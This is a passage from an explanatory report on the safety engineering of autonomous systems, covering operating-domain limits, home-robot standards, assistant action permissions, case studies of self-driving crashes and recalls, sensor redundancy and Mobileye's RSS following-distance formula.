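The aim is to make the sets of known and unknown unsafe scenarios small enough, since nobody can prove that the unknown set is empty. Limiting the operating domain shrinks both sets. A developer who excludes freeways removes every unsafe freeway scenario, including those nobody has imagined, as long as the car stays off freeways.

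The pedestrian on the wet road shows how a hazard can lead to a limit. Suppose the car is travelling at 35 mph, reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which is plausible on a wet surface. It needs about 38 metres to stop. If rain and darkness prevent it from recognising the pedestrian until it is 25 metres away, it will hit them at about 23 mph. No part has failed, so better brake electronics would not help. A sensor that detected people at 40 metres would remove the problem, but until the car has one, the designer can lower its speed. At 25 mph it stops in about 21 metres, so the taxi's domain has a lower speed limit for wet roads after dark.

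### Home robots and the problem of falling over

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots that work among people outside industry and medicine. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. Its planned replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was in the final approval phase in June 2026 and covers both personal and professional service robots. It bases its requirements on the conditions for physical contact between robots and people. A fence can prevent such contact in a factory, but a home robot can't avoid it when handing someone a cup. According to CEN's *Robotics* (2024), the 2024 draft had no requirements for carrying people, so it would not have been enough for a robot that carries its owner upstairs.

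Two-legged robots pose a further problem because they stay upright only while their motors are working, so cutting the power, the usual way to make a machine safe, can make them fall over. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* addresses such machines, but it was still a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in developing the standard, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the project began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which implies completion around mid-2028. The standard will apply only to workplaces closed to the public, and it leaves household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482.

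The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It requires machines to be stable enough not to overturn during any action. If a machine loses power or its network connection, this must not create a hazardous situation, and the machine must not drop what it is holding. Its emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". For a walking robot, these rules probably mean keeping enough energy in reserve to put down its load and kneel before the motors switch off. The connection rule also matters for robots like NEO that rely on remote employees, since the connection may fail while the robot is carrying hot soup.

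Under the same law, autonomous machines whose behaviour can change through learning must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". This is close to an operating domain, and its usefulness depends on how the maker words the task. "Housework" would permit almost anything. "Moving listed objects between the table, the sink and the dishwasher" is specific enough to test, but it would stop the robot from putting a plate on the sideboard when the sink is full.

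It is less clear whether the regulation covers home robots. It excludes household appliances that come under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment directives, but its list of definitions doesn't include "household appliance". A wireless humanoid sold for chores might therefore be excluded. A maker should settle this with the authorities before finishing the design, since the answer determines which law the robot must comply with.

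The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. Functions that serve only convenience don't count. In a memorandum included in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), the UK government expects relatively few machines to meet the high-risk threshold at present. The line between safety and convenience will be hard to draw in a home robot if the same software selects which plate to pick up and controls how fast the arm swings past a child.

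Suppose a 1.6-metre robot's battery fails while it is carrying plates, and the robot falls on a toddler. It could hit anyone within about its own height, or a little further with its arms stretched out, which is why its domain has a 2-metre limit. A wheeled base that stays upright without power would remove most of this hazard. Such a robot couldn't climb stairs, but its domain already excludes them. If the maker insists on legs, the robot needs a second battery that lasts long enough for it to kneel, and sensors that stop it from approaching children. A warning to parents can only supplement these measures, because toddlers move quickly and parents look away.

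### Sorting an assistant's actions

A personal assistant has no moving parts, so its hazards come from the actions it takes. The European Union judges categories of machinery partly by whether the harm they could cause is reversible and how many people it could affect. A designer can sort an assistant's actions by the same two criteria and decide which ones it may take on its own.

| | Affects only the user | Affects other people |
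|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Draft a message, add a private calendar entry, buy a refundable ticket: act alone | Send a calendar invitation, reserve a refundable seat for a companion: act alone for people the user has named, then report it |
| Costly or impossible to undo | Buy a non-refundable ticket, permanently delete a file: ask first | Send a message, pay someone, cancel a shared booking: ask first, and show exactly who will receive or lose what |

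The result is a first draft of the authorization scope, the set of actions a user has permitted the assistant to take, though making software obey that scope is a separate problem. The user may want to change some entries. For example, someone who sends routine delivery confirmations all day might let the assistant send them without approval, while a lawyer might want to approve even calendar invitations.

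An action's place in the table can depend on timing and quantity. If a fare allows free cancellation for 24 hours, buying it is reversible only during that time, and a user who reads confirmations once a week will usually find out too late. A user can easily move one misfiled email back, but moving ten thousand is impractical unless the assistant recorded where they came from. A scope should therefore limit how many actions the assistant takes in a given time as well as which kinds.

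Suppose a user asks the assistant to send the itinerary to Anna, and the address book has two Annas. The assistant picks the wrong one and attaches a booking file that contains a companion's passport number. It can't take the message back, and the companion never agreed to the assistant's use. The best countermeasure is to keep passport numbers out of the files the assistant can attach, since most recipients need only flight times. The next best is for the assistant to show the user the full address and the attachments before sending. A ten-minute delay before the message goes out also helps, but only if the user notices the mistake in time to cancel.

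### What narrow limits cost

Each limit prevents some useful work as well as some risk, and the losses compound. Suppose a self-driving taxi's service area includes 90% of the places people want to go, and the weather is suitable 90% of the time. If a trip's two ends and the weather are independent, the taxi can serve only 73% of trips. The missing trips may be the ones people most need, such as a journey home in a snowstorm. Some of those people will drive themselves, so a limit that reduces the taxi's own crashes may not reduce crashes overall. Narrow limits also cause more handovers to people, and users of an assistant that asks about everything learn to approve without reading.

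Developers want to widen the limits of use over time, but their safety record applies to the old limits. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, examines how far an insurer can rely on such a record, using 648 Waymo crashes and 116 million miles in four US metropolitan areas. Even for a city where the cars already drove, the model gave the city's own crash record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46 in estimating its risk, and pooled information supplied the rest. The model also treats each software release as a possible change in risk, so a record loses some of its value even if the cars stay on the same streets.

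Distance is a poor guide to where a record will still apply. Jang notes that downtown Phoenix is more like downtown Austin than its own suburbs in street grid and pedestrian patterns. A developer might therefore do better to expand to similar streets elsewhere than to the next district. The study doesn't establish how best to measure similarity, since its analysis suggests that about twelve cities would be needed to detect the advantage of its learned measure.

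### When a machine doesn't notice that it has left its limits

A fallback begins only when the machine, or someone watching it, detects that it is needed. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one won't pull over or, if it is a Level 3 car, prompt its user to take over. The condition that takes a machine outside its domain may also disable the check meant to detect it. Fog degrades the cameras that the car uses to judge visibility, and a robot that can't detect a child behind a chair will operate as if no child is near.

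A machine can use a separate source of information, such as a weather service or the road authority's list of closures, to check whether it is still inside its domain. Its designers can also require positive evidence that it is inside, so that a blocked camera counts as a reason to stop. The machine can begin its fallback before it reaches the limit, for example at 150 metres of visibility instead of 100. Indirect signs may reveal what the direct check missed. A car can check for disagreement between its map and its cameras, and an assistant can treat several user corrections in a row as a sign that it has misunderstood the task.

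None of these checks will be perfect, and in a large fleet even a low error rate produces many errors. Suppose 1% of 500,000 weekly trips leave the domain, and a monitor detects 99% of those cases but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other trips. It would miss 50 cases a week, and half of its 9,900 alarms would be false. A more sensitive monitor would miss fewer cases but cause more needless stops, some of them in traffic. Adding a second monitor with the same detection rate would reduce the misses to about one every two weeks if their errors were independent, but if both relied on the same cameras, fog would make them fail at the same time.

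## How self-driving vehicles fail

A car can stay inside its operating domain, detect a hazard and still do the wrong thing. After detecting something, it must predict what the thing will do, choose a response, keep track of the scene as it changes, and get help if it can't handle the situation. Engineers who sort failures by the step that went wrong can look for the same weakness in other cars. They learn less by sorting failures by injuries, since the same error may kill someone or go unnoticed.

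### A wrong prediction about a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of how the software classified her and predicted her path.

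| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
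| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its label and past positions. It normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, but it assigned no destination to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Each time the woman's label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A much simpler program that ignored labels and compared her positions could have detected something crossing towards the car's lane.

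Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software did not predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk until it had tracked them continuously as pedestrians. Uber knew that people crossed this way and trained its test drivers to watch for them. Its cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times.

When the software finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. After the delay, the software was designed to brake with the maximum force allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Since it wouldn't, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, hitting the woman at 39 mph.

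The logged speeds suggest that the car was about 22 metres away when the delay began. If it had reached the permitted braking of 7 metres per second squared within a third of a second, it would have hit her at roughly 23 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph. The earlier errors mattered far more, because the car was 107 metres away at the first detection and could have stopped in about 28 metres once it was braking fully.

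The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber solved the interference problem and left Volvo's braking on. It also removed the one-second delay and changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the label changed.

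### A supervisor who stops watching

Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to catch such errors. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance lasted about five seconds, and the car travelled roughly 100 metres in that time.

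She had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to pay less attention, which investigators call automation complacency. Uber had made this more likely in late 2017 by cutting the crew of each car from two people to one. Its cameras filmed the drivers, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in under a year, so the problem went beyond one driver. Uber employed 254 drivers in Tempe at the time of the crash.

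A supervisor's complacency can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its supervisor catches 99% of these errors, so one gets through every 100,000 miles. If engineers make the system ten times better but the supervisor, now bored, catches only 80%, one gets through every 50,000 miles.

Owners of cars with Level 2 driver assistance must supervise the car, as Uber's test driver had to, but no employer checks on them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It concluded that Tesla's measures for keeping drivers attentive were too weak, given how freely drivers could use the system. Tesla had recalled about two million cars the previous December to strengthen those measures, but further crashes led NHTSA to open an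 inquiry into whether the change had worked. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating traffic violations, such as running red lights, by cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which also requires supervision. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites 58 incident reports behind that investigation.

When a self-driving car runs a red light under a driver's supervision, the software has failed to stop and the driver has failed to intervene. If the maker only blames the driver, the software's error remains, but fixing only the software may make the driver even less attentive.

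### A harmful action after a collision

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise told NHTSA that its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to move out of traffic after some collisions. This is often sensible, because a car stopped in a live lane may cause a second crash. But moving is safe only if the car has a safe place to go and nobody is beneath it, and the software had lost track of the woman under the car.

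Waiting was the better choice even if the car could not tell where the pedestrian was, because waiting would have blocked a lane for a few minutes, while moving could have killed her. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 10,000. There is no basis for putting the chance that low when a car has just hit a pedestrian and can no longer locate them.

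California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state's motor vehicle department believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

### A hazard detected but underestimated

The Uber car misjudged a person's movement, and the Cruise car lost track of a person. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, even though it had detected the water. Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio, Texas, during severe weather. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. Waymo recalled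 3,791 vehicles because the same software could make any of them slow down for a flood on a higher-speed road without stopping.

Slowing down is a good first response to an uncertain hazard because it gives the car time to collect more information. But the car also needs a rule for what to do if it is still uncertain when it reaches the water, since it can lose control in deep water even at low speed. Waymo gave no cause in the filing, so outsiders can't tell whether the software underestimated the depth, which would call for better perception, or gave too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road, which would call for a different decision rule.

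As an immediate remedy, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls on the day of the event to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. This was a quick and reasonable way to reduce exposure, but it could do little about a burst water main on a dry day, because weather forecasts would not predict the flooding and the car might respond as before. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May.

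### An instruction lost from view

Two days after that filing, another Waymo car crashed at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports Waymo's account of the crash. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction appeared clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

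The car's first response was correct, so it would have passed a test that ended when it stopped. It erred a few moments later, when the officer was hidden but the instruction still applied. Drivers understand that an order to wait lasts until someone withdraws it, even if a passing lorry hides the officer.

TecnoAndroid concludes that the system kept no memory of the gesture. That fits the sequence of events, but the software could instead have stored the signal and let it expire, or stored it and then given priority to the apparently empty junction. A longer memory would fix the first two faults but not the third, and the car might then wait indefinitely if the officer left. The software therefore needs a way to remember an instruction and a rule for when it ends.

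Waymo's 2025 recall over stopped school buses involved a similar sequence. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped and then started moving again while the bus's lights were still flashing.

### Many cars needing help at once

A fallback that works for one car may fail when hundreds use it together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dead signal as a four-way stop, but its cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm what they had detected. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog, which left some cars waiting and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service during the disruption.

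Each request might have been a sensible precaution if only one junction had been dark. But one event made many cars request help at once, so the company could not plan its staffing as if requests were independent.

Such a system can clog suddenly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 800 cars are on the road, and each moving car meets a dark signal every four minutes and asks for help at one signal in four. The cars initially send 50 requests a minute, but twenty remote workers, each taking half a minute per request, can answer only 40. The queue grows until about 160 cars are standing still, each for around four minutes. The cars still moving then send 40 requests a minute, which the workers can handle. If the cars asked at one signal in eight, they would send only 25 requests a minute, and the queue would almost disappear, with about a dozen cars waiting at any moment.

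Halving the requests therefore reduces the number of stationary cars by more than 90%. The same change would hardly matter on a normal day, when staff have time to spare, so the company could easily overlook its value. The model also leaves out the way stationary cars obstruct other traffic, possibly including the crews trying to restore power.

### The disputed collision in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo, as reported in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026), the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said that, by its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at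 14 mph.

Waymo's comparison with a human driver is plausible about reaction times, but Waymo assumes the person would also have been driving at 17 mph. Suppose the car began braking 0.3 seconds after the child appeared and slowed by 7 metres per second squared. It would have travelled about 5.9 metres before hitting the child at 6 mph. A person driving at 17 mph with a one-second reaction time would travel 7.6 metres before braking, and would hit the child at full speed, which is worse than Waymo's estimate. But a person who had already slowed to 10 mph because of the school and the parked cars would, with the same reaction time and braking, stop in about 5.9 metres, with little or no impact.

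Waymo could therefore be right that its car reacted better than a person would have, even if a careful driver might have avoided the collision. That depends on what the car could detect before the child appeared, such as other children or a crossing guard, and on whether those signs called for a lower speed. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it said it would examine whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. The NTSB is also investigating. The Straits Times mentioned both investigations in November 2026 but reported no findings from either. The public evidence about the car's braking still comes mainly from Waymo, so it is too early to call the collision a failure or a success of the software.

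### How these failures could have shown earlier

Most of these events happened because a rule that usually works failed, and better sensors alone would not have prevented them. The Uber car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the Waymo cars detected the floodwater and the officer. The rules had sensible purposes: delaying an emergency stop reduces false alarms, pulling over clears the road, and asking for help is prudent when a traffic signal is dark. But each rule depends on an assumption that its designers could have written down, and they could then have tested the car in situations where that assumption was false.

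| Failure | Assumption behind the design | An earlier way to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's prediction | An object keeps the same label while the car tracks it | Search the logs for objects whose labels keep changing; have a dummy push a bicycle across mid-block |
| Uber's supervision | The person in the seat is watching | Review a random sample of cabin video every week |
| Cruise's response | Nobody is under the car after a crash | Repeat collision tests with a dummy left beneath or against the car |
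| Waymo and the flood | Slowing down is enough | Increase the water depth step by step at each speed limit |
| Waymo and the officer | A clear junction means that the car may go | Drive a lorry between the officer and the stopped car |
| Waymo and the power cut | Only a few cars need help at once | Simulate every traffic light in a district failing together |

Crash records would have been a poor warning of the Tempe crash. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, so most would have looked like other drivers' mistakes. The changing labels were a better sign of danger, because they could appear in the data whenever the software had trouble with an object, whether or not a collision followed.

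Mack Hogan, who sees driving as social behaviour as well as rule-following, is less hopeful about finding such problems in advance. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, he asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer's detour leads onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. He expects companies to solve these problems one at a time as they meet them, as human drivers do. He is probably right about improvised situations, because there is no limit to how many can arise. But a lorry blocking a car's view of an officer is an ordinary event at a busy junction, and his own two questions show that people can think of such cases before a crash.

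The table was made in hindsight, which makes the work look easier than it would have been. A developer has thousands of rules and can't test every way each one could fail. The best rules to test first are those that let a car move after it has stopped, or continue after it has detected a possible danger, because a wrong assumption there can move a car from a safe position into a collision.

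## Building a self-driving vehicle that handles unfamiliar situations

Suppose cones close one side of a two-way street, and a road worker waves traffic past them through the oncoming lane. Most drivers would find this routine, but it is harder for a driverless taxi because its map shows the closed lane as open, the road markings forbid crossing the centre line, and the signal to cross comes from someone who isn't a police officer. The taxi has to detect the scene, interpret it, predict what people will do, plan a path and follow it. An error at any of these steps could make it drive in among the workers.

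### One closed lane, from sensing to control

Cameras record the colour and shape of objects, including the worker's hand. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. The taxi's sensing is robust if at least two sensors cover every part of the road, so that if mud blocks one, another still works. The taxi must also detect the mud, because a blocked camera and an empty road can both produce a picture without cones.

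Perception software identifies the objects in these measurements and works out what they mean. It has to find each cone, recognise that the cones form a line and infer that the lane behind them is closed. It should use more than one clue. If a lorry has knocked over half the cones, a warning sign, flashing lights and people in bright vests may still show that the lane is closed.

In June 2026, Waymo approved a recall after seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May (Jacobs, *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*). According to the filing, the cars failed to recognise construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better cone detection alone would not fix the second problem, because a car that swerves through a gap in the cones to avoid a merging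 lorry may already have recognised the zone. Waymo also planned to improve how its cars detect that they are already inside a zone, which is sensible because any detector will miss some zones and the car then needs a way out.

A road worker's wave is harder to interpret than a traffic cone. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to interpret scenes such as an officer's hand signals. These models are too slow for real-time control and poor at judging positions, so a faster network handles the immediate driving while the vision-language model supplies hints about what the scene means.

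The vehicle should predict several possible futures and give each a probability. A road worker waving cars through may keep waving, turn a sign to "stop" or step backwards into the lane. If there is a 95% chance that an oncoming van will wait, a plan that works only if the van waits will fail one time in twenty.

The planner therefore looks for a path that stays safe under every plausible prediction. The taxi might creep forward until its sensors can see past the parked lorry, and move fully into the oncoming lane only when it can clear the whole closure. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a planner from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, that makes a new decision every tenth of a second but plans perhaps ten seconds ahead. Deciding often lets the planner correct for wrong predictions, and planning further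 ahead keeps the car from entering a gap it can't leave.

Control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking commands. If the roadworks have left gravel on the street, a brake command will slow the taxi less than usual, so the controller has to compare the taxi's actual movement with the plan and correct the difference. Tesla's software sends such commands 36 times a second.

### Redundancy and failures with a common cause

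Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over if a brake fails, so it needs backups for the parts that stop and steer it as well as for its sensors. It might have a second computer that can bring it to a halt, two brake actuators on separate power supplies, and a steering motor with two independent sets of electronics. The backups only need to bring the car to a safe stop, so the second computer can run much simpler software. The car should test the backups before each trip, because they can fail unnoticed.

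A second braking system adds much less protection if a single fault can disable both. Suppose each system fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred comes from something that disables both, such as damage to a shared cable, they will fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Better brakes would do little to reduce that rate until the maker separated the wiring.

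A car's main and backup computers can fail from the same cause, such as heat, water, a bad batch of parts or, above all, software. Two identical computers that run the same program on the same data will make the same mistake about cones closing a lane, so the second computer helps if a chip burns out but not if the program is wrong. Makers can reduce this risk by using different methods for the main system and the backup, although engineers who work from the same specification may still share a mistaken assumption. A software error in one car is also normally present in the rest of the fleet, so sending another taxi to the same lane won't help.

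Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect any object, partly because engineers can then validate each separately. Companies disagree about whether this requires different kinds of sensor.

### Lidar, radar and cameras, or cameras alone

Waymo uses lidar for precise three-dimensional shape, cameras for road signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar for speed and for sensing through heavy rain, fog or dust. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues for this combination in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He says visibility was far better with all three than when the company removed one or more, and that AI can't make sense of something the sensors never recorded.

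Tesla relies on cameras. In the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), who heads the company's AI team, argues that people drive with their eyes, so cameras must already supply enough information, and the remaining problem is getting AI to extract it. He considers the other sensors a holdover from the late 2000s, when software could not interpret video well enough. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, goes further and claims that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention" (quoted in Electrek, 2025), which arises when sensors disagree and the software must decide which to rely on.

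Contention between sensors is a problem if the software handles it crudely. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and each report a false obstacle on one clear stretch in 1,000, independently. A car that brakes when either reports an obstacle will miss only one in a million, but it will brake needlessly about twice as often as with one sensor. A car that brakes only when both report an obstacle will almost never brake needlessly, but it will miss about two in 1,000, more than with the camera alone. Software that weighs the sensors according to conditions, for example by relying more on radar in fog, can do better than either rule. Contention is therefore only a weak reason to remove sensors instead of combining them carefully.

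Neither company's mileage settles whether self-driving cars need more than cameras. Elluswamy says that Teslas travel at least twice as far between collisions under Full Self-Driving as under manual driving. But a driver was supervising for nearly all of the Full Self-Driving miles, so the figure measures the cameras and the driver together. Tesla's taxi service in Austin, which stopped carrying safety monitors in January 2026, is a better test. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles show that three kinds of sensor can support a large service, but not that all three are necessary. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry favour Waymo because of its head start.

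The main question is whether the remaining errors come from missing information or poor interpretation. In daylight, cameras capture the worker's wave, and lidar adds little to help interpret it. At night on a wet road, lidar may detect an unlit barrier that hardly shows on video. Waymo's cars drove between cones even though they carried all three sensors, which supports Elluswamy's view that interpretation matters most. But a car may still need the other sensors, since people, who drive by sight, also crash in darkness and fog. When nobody can take over, the case for using different kinds of sensor is stronger than the case for cameras alone, because different sensors are less likely to fail at the same time.

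### Separate modules, a single network, and a checker

In a modular system, one program might find objects, another predict their movement and a third choose a path. Engineers can test each program against known answers and trace a failure to the one that caused it. But each program passes on only part of its information. For example, if a pedestrian is waving at the car and the first program reports only "pedestrian, standing", the program that chooses the path gets no information about the wave.

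Elluswamy gives the example of a puddle that a car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. A rule to avoid puddles then conflicts with a rule to stay out of that lane. Which rule the car should break depends on whether another car is coming and whether the view is clear enough to tell. He argues that engineers can't write separate rules for every such combination. Tesla instead uses a single neural network that takes in sound, video from eight cameras, and the car's speed and route, and directly produces steering and acceleration. Engineers train the network "end to end", adjusting all of it together according to the quality of the final driving.

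Elluswamy estimates that such a network receives about two billion tokens, or small units of data, in 30 seconds of input, from which it must produce two numbers. It must ignore much of this input, and he acknowledges that it can learn spurious correlations. In the closed lane, it might learn to move when the car ahead moves instead of when the worker waves. Both habits would look correct in most recordings. They would differ only when the taxi was first in the queue or the car ahead disobeyed the worker, and following a disobedient car could cause a crash.

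Waymo's and Tesla's systems differ less than the companies' marketing suggests. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, not how it is designed. Engineers can keep several modules and still train them together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which a fast network combines the sensor data, a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder uses both to predict other road users' behaviour and generate the car's path. These parts exchange learned representations, which carry more detail than labels such as "pedestrian", but they also produce explicit lists of objects that other software can check. Tesla can make its network report the positions of nearby vehicles or explain a road closure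 in words, though the network doesn't need to do so while driving.

The British company Wayve sells driving software to carmakers such as Nissan, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Wayve trains one large network for the whole driving task and argues that this adapts more easily to new cities. However, Understanding AI noticed that Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but found no details of how it works.

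Waymo adds a separate checker, which compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic law and can veto it. Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale of its operations. Checking a path is easier than generating one, so engineers can examine the checker more thoroughly than the planner. But a veto is useful only if the car has something safe to do instead, such as following an earlier path that ends in a stop. The checker may also miss the same things as the planner. In Waymo's 2025 description, the decoder that generates the path also produces signals for validating it, so if the main model missed a worker, the checker might too.

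In the case of the taxi at the cones, the checker should let the worker's signal override the centre line, but never the requirement for a clear path. If it always forbade crossing the line, it would reject the only way past, and the taxi would block the street. But a checker that permitted crossing whenever someone waved could let a prankster send the taxi into oncoming traffic.

### A formula for following distance

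Some of a checker's limits can be exact. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is Mobileye's attempt to turn a driver's legal duty of care into mathematics. It formalises five rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something that others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

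To apply the rule about hitting someone from behind, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a bad but plausible case. The front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only gently. The smallest safe gap between the cars is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B.

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking it will then apply, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

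Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, or about 45 mph, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 m in its response time at its original speed, plus 0.4 m because it is accelerating. It is then moving at 21.5 m/s and needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The gap must therefore be 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m, slightly more than two seconds of travel.

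| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The rear car takes 1 s to respond | 63 m |
| The rear car always brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| The front car is stationary | 68 m |

The guarantee depends on these numbers being right. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the rear car has allowed for 8, the rear car could hit it at about 6 m/s. A front car that crashes into a stopped lorry will decelerate even faster. The formula also assumes that the front car doesn't reverse, that the rear car's brakes work, and that its sensors measure distance and speed correctly. A planner could assume unlimited braking ahead, but it would then have to treat every moving car as stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because the values determine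 how much caution each driver owes the others.

Given those conditions, the rear car never hits the car in front, because whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car responds in time and brakes until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restates this result and the one for cars approaching head-on as theorems for formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a design meets its specification.

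RSS treats pedestrians in a similar way. If someone standing in a residential street is assumed to have a response delay of half a second and to accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², the car must be able to stop before coming within 50 cm of them. It must also allow for people and vehicles hidden behind obstacles, assuming they move at reasonable speeds. At the roadworks, these rules would keep the taxi away from the worker and the car ahead, but a car could follow all of them and still drive into a construction zone because they do not cover whether a lane is open.

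### Training on rare cases

Large fleets record many unusual events, but far more ordinary driving. Elluswamy estimates that Tesla's customers' cars could supply 500 years of driving data every day. Most of it would be useless for training, so the company selects clips that contain something unusual, such as a school bus or a crossing fire engine. An engineer improving how a car handles closed lanes could search for cones, drivers who cross a centre line, or places where many cars depart from the map in the same way.

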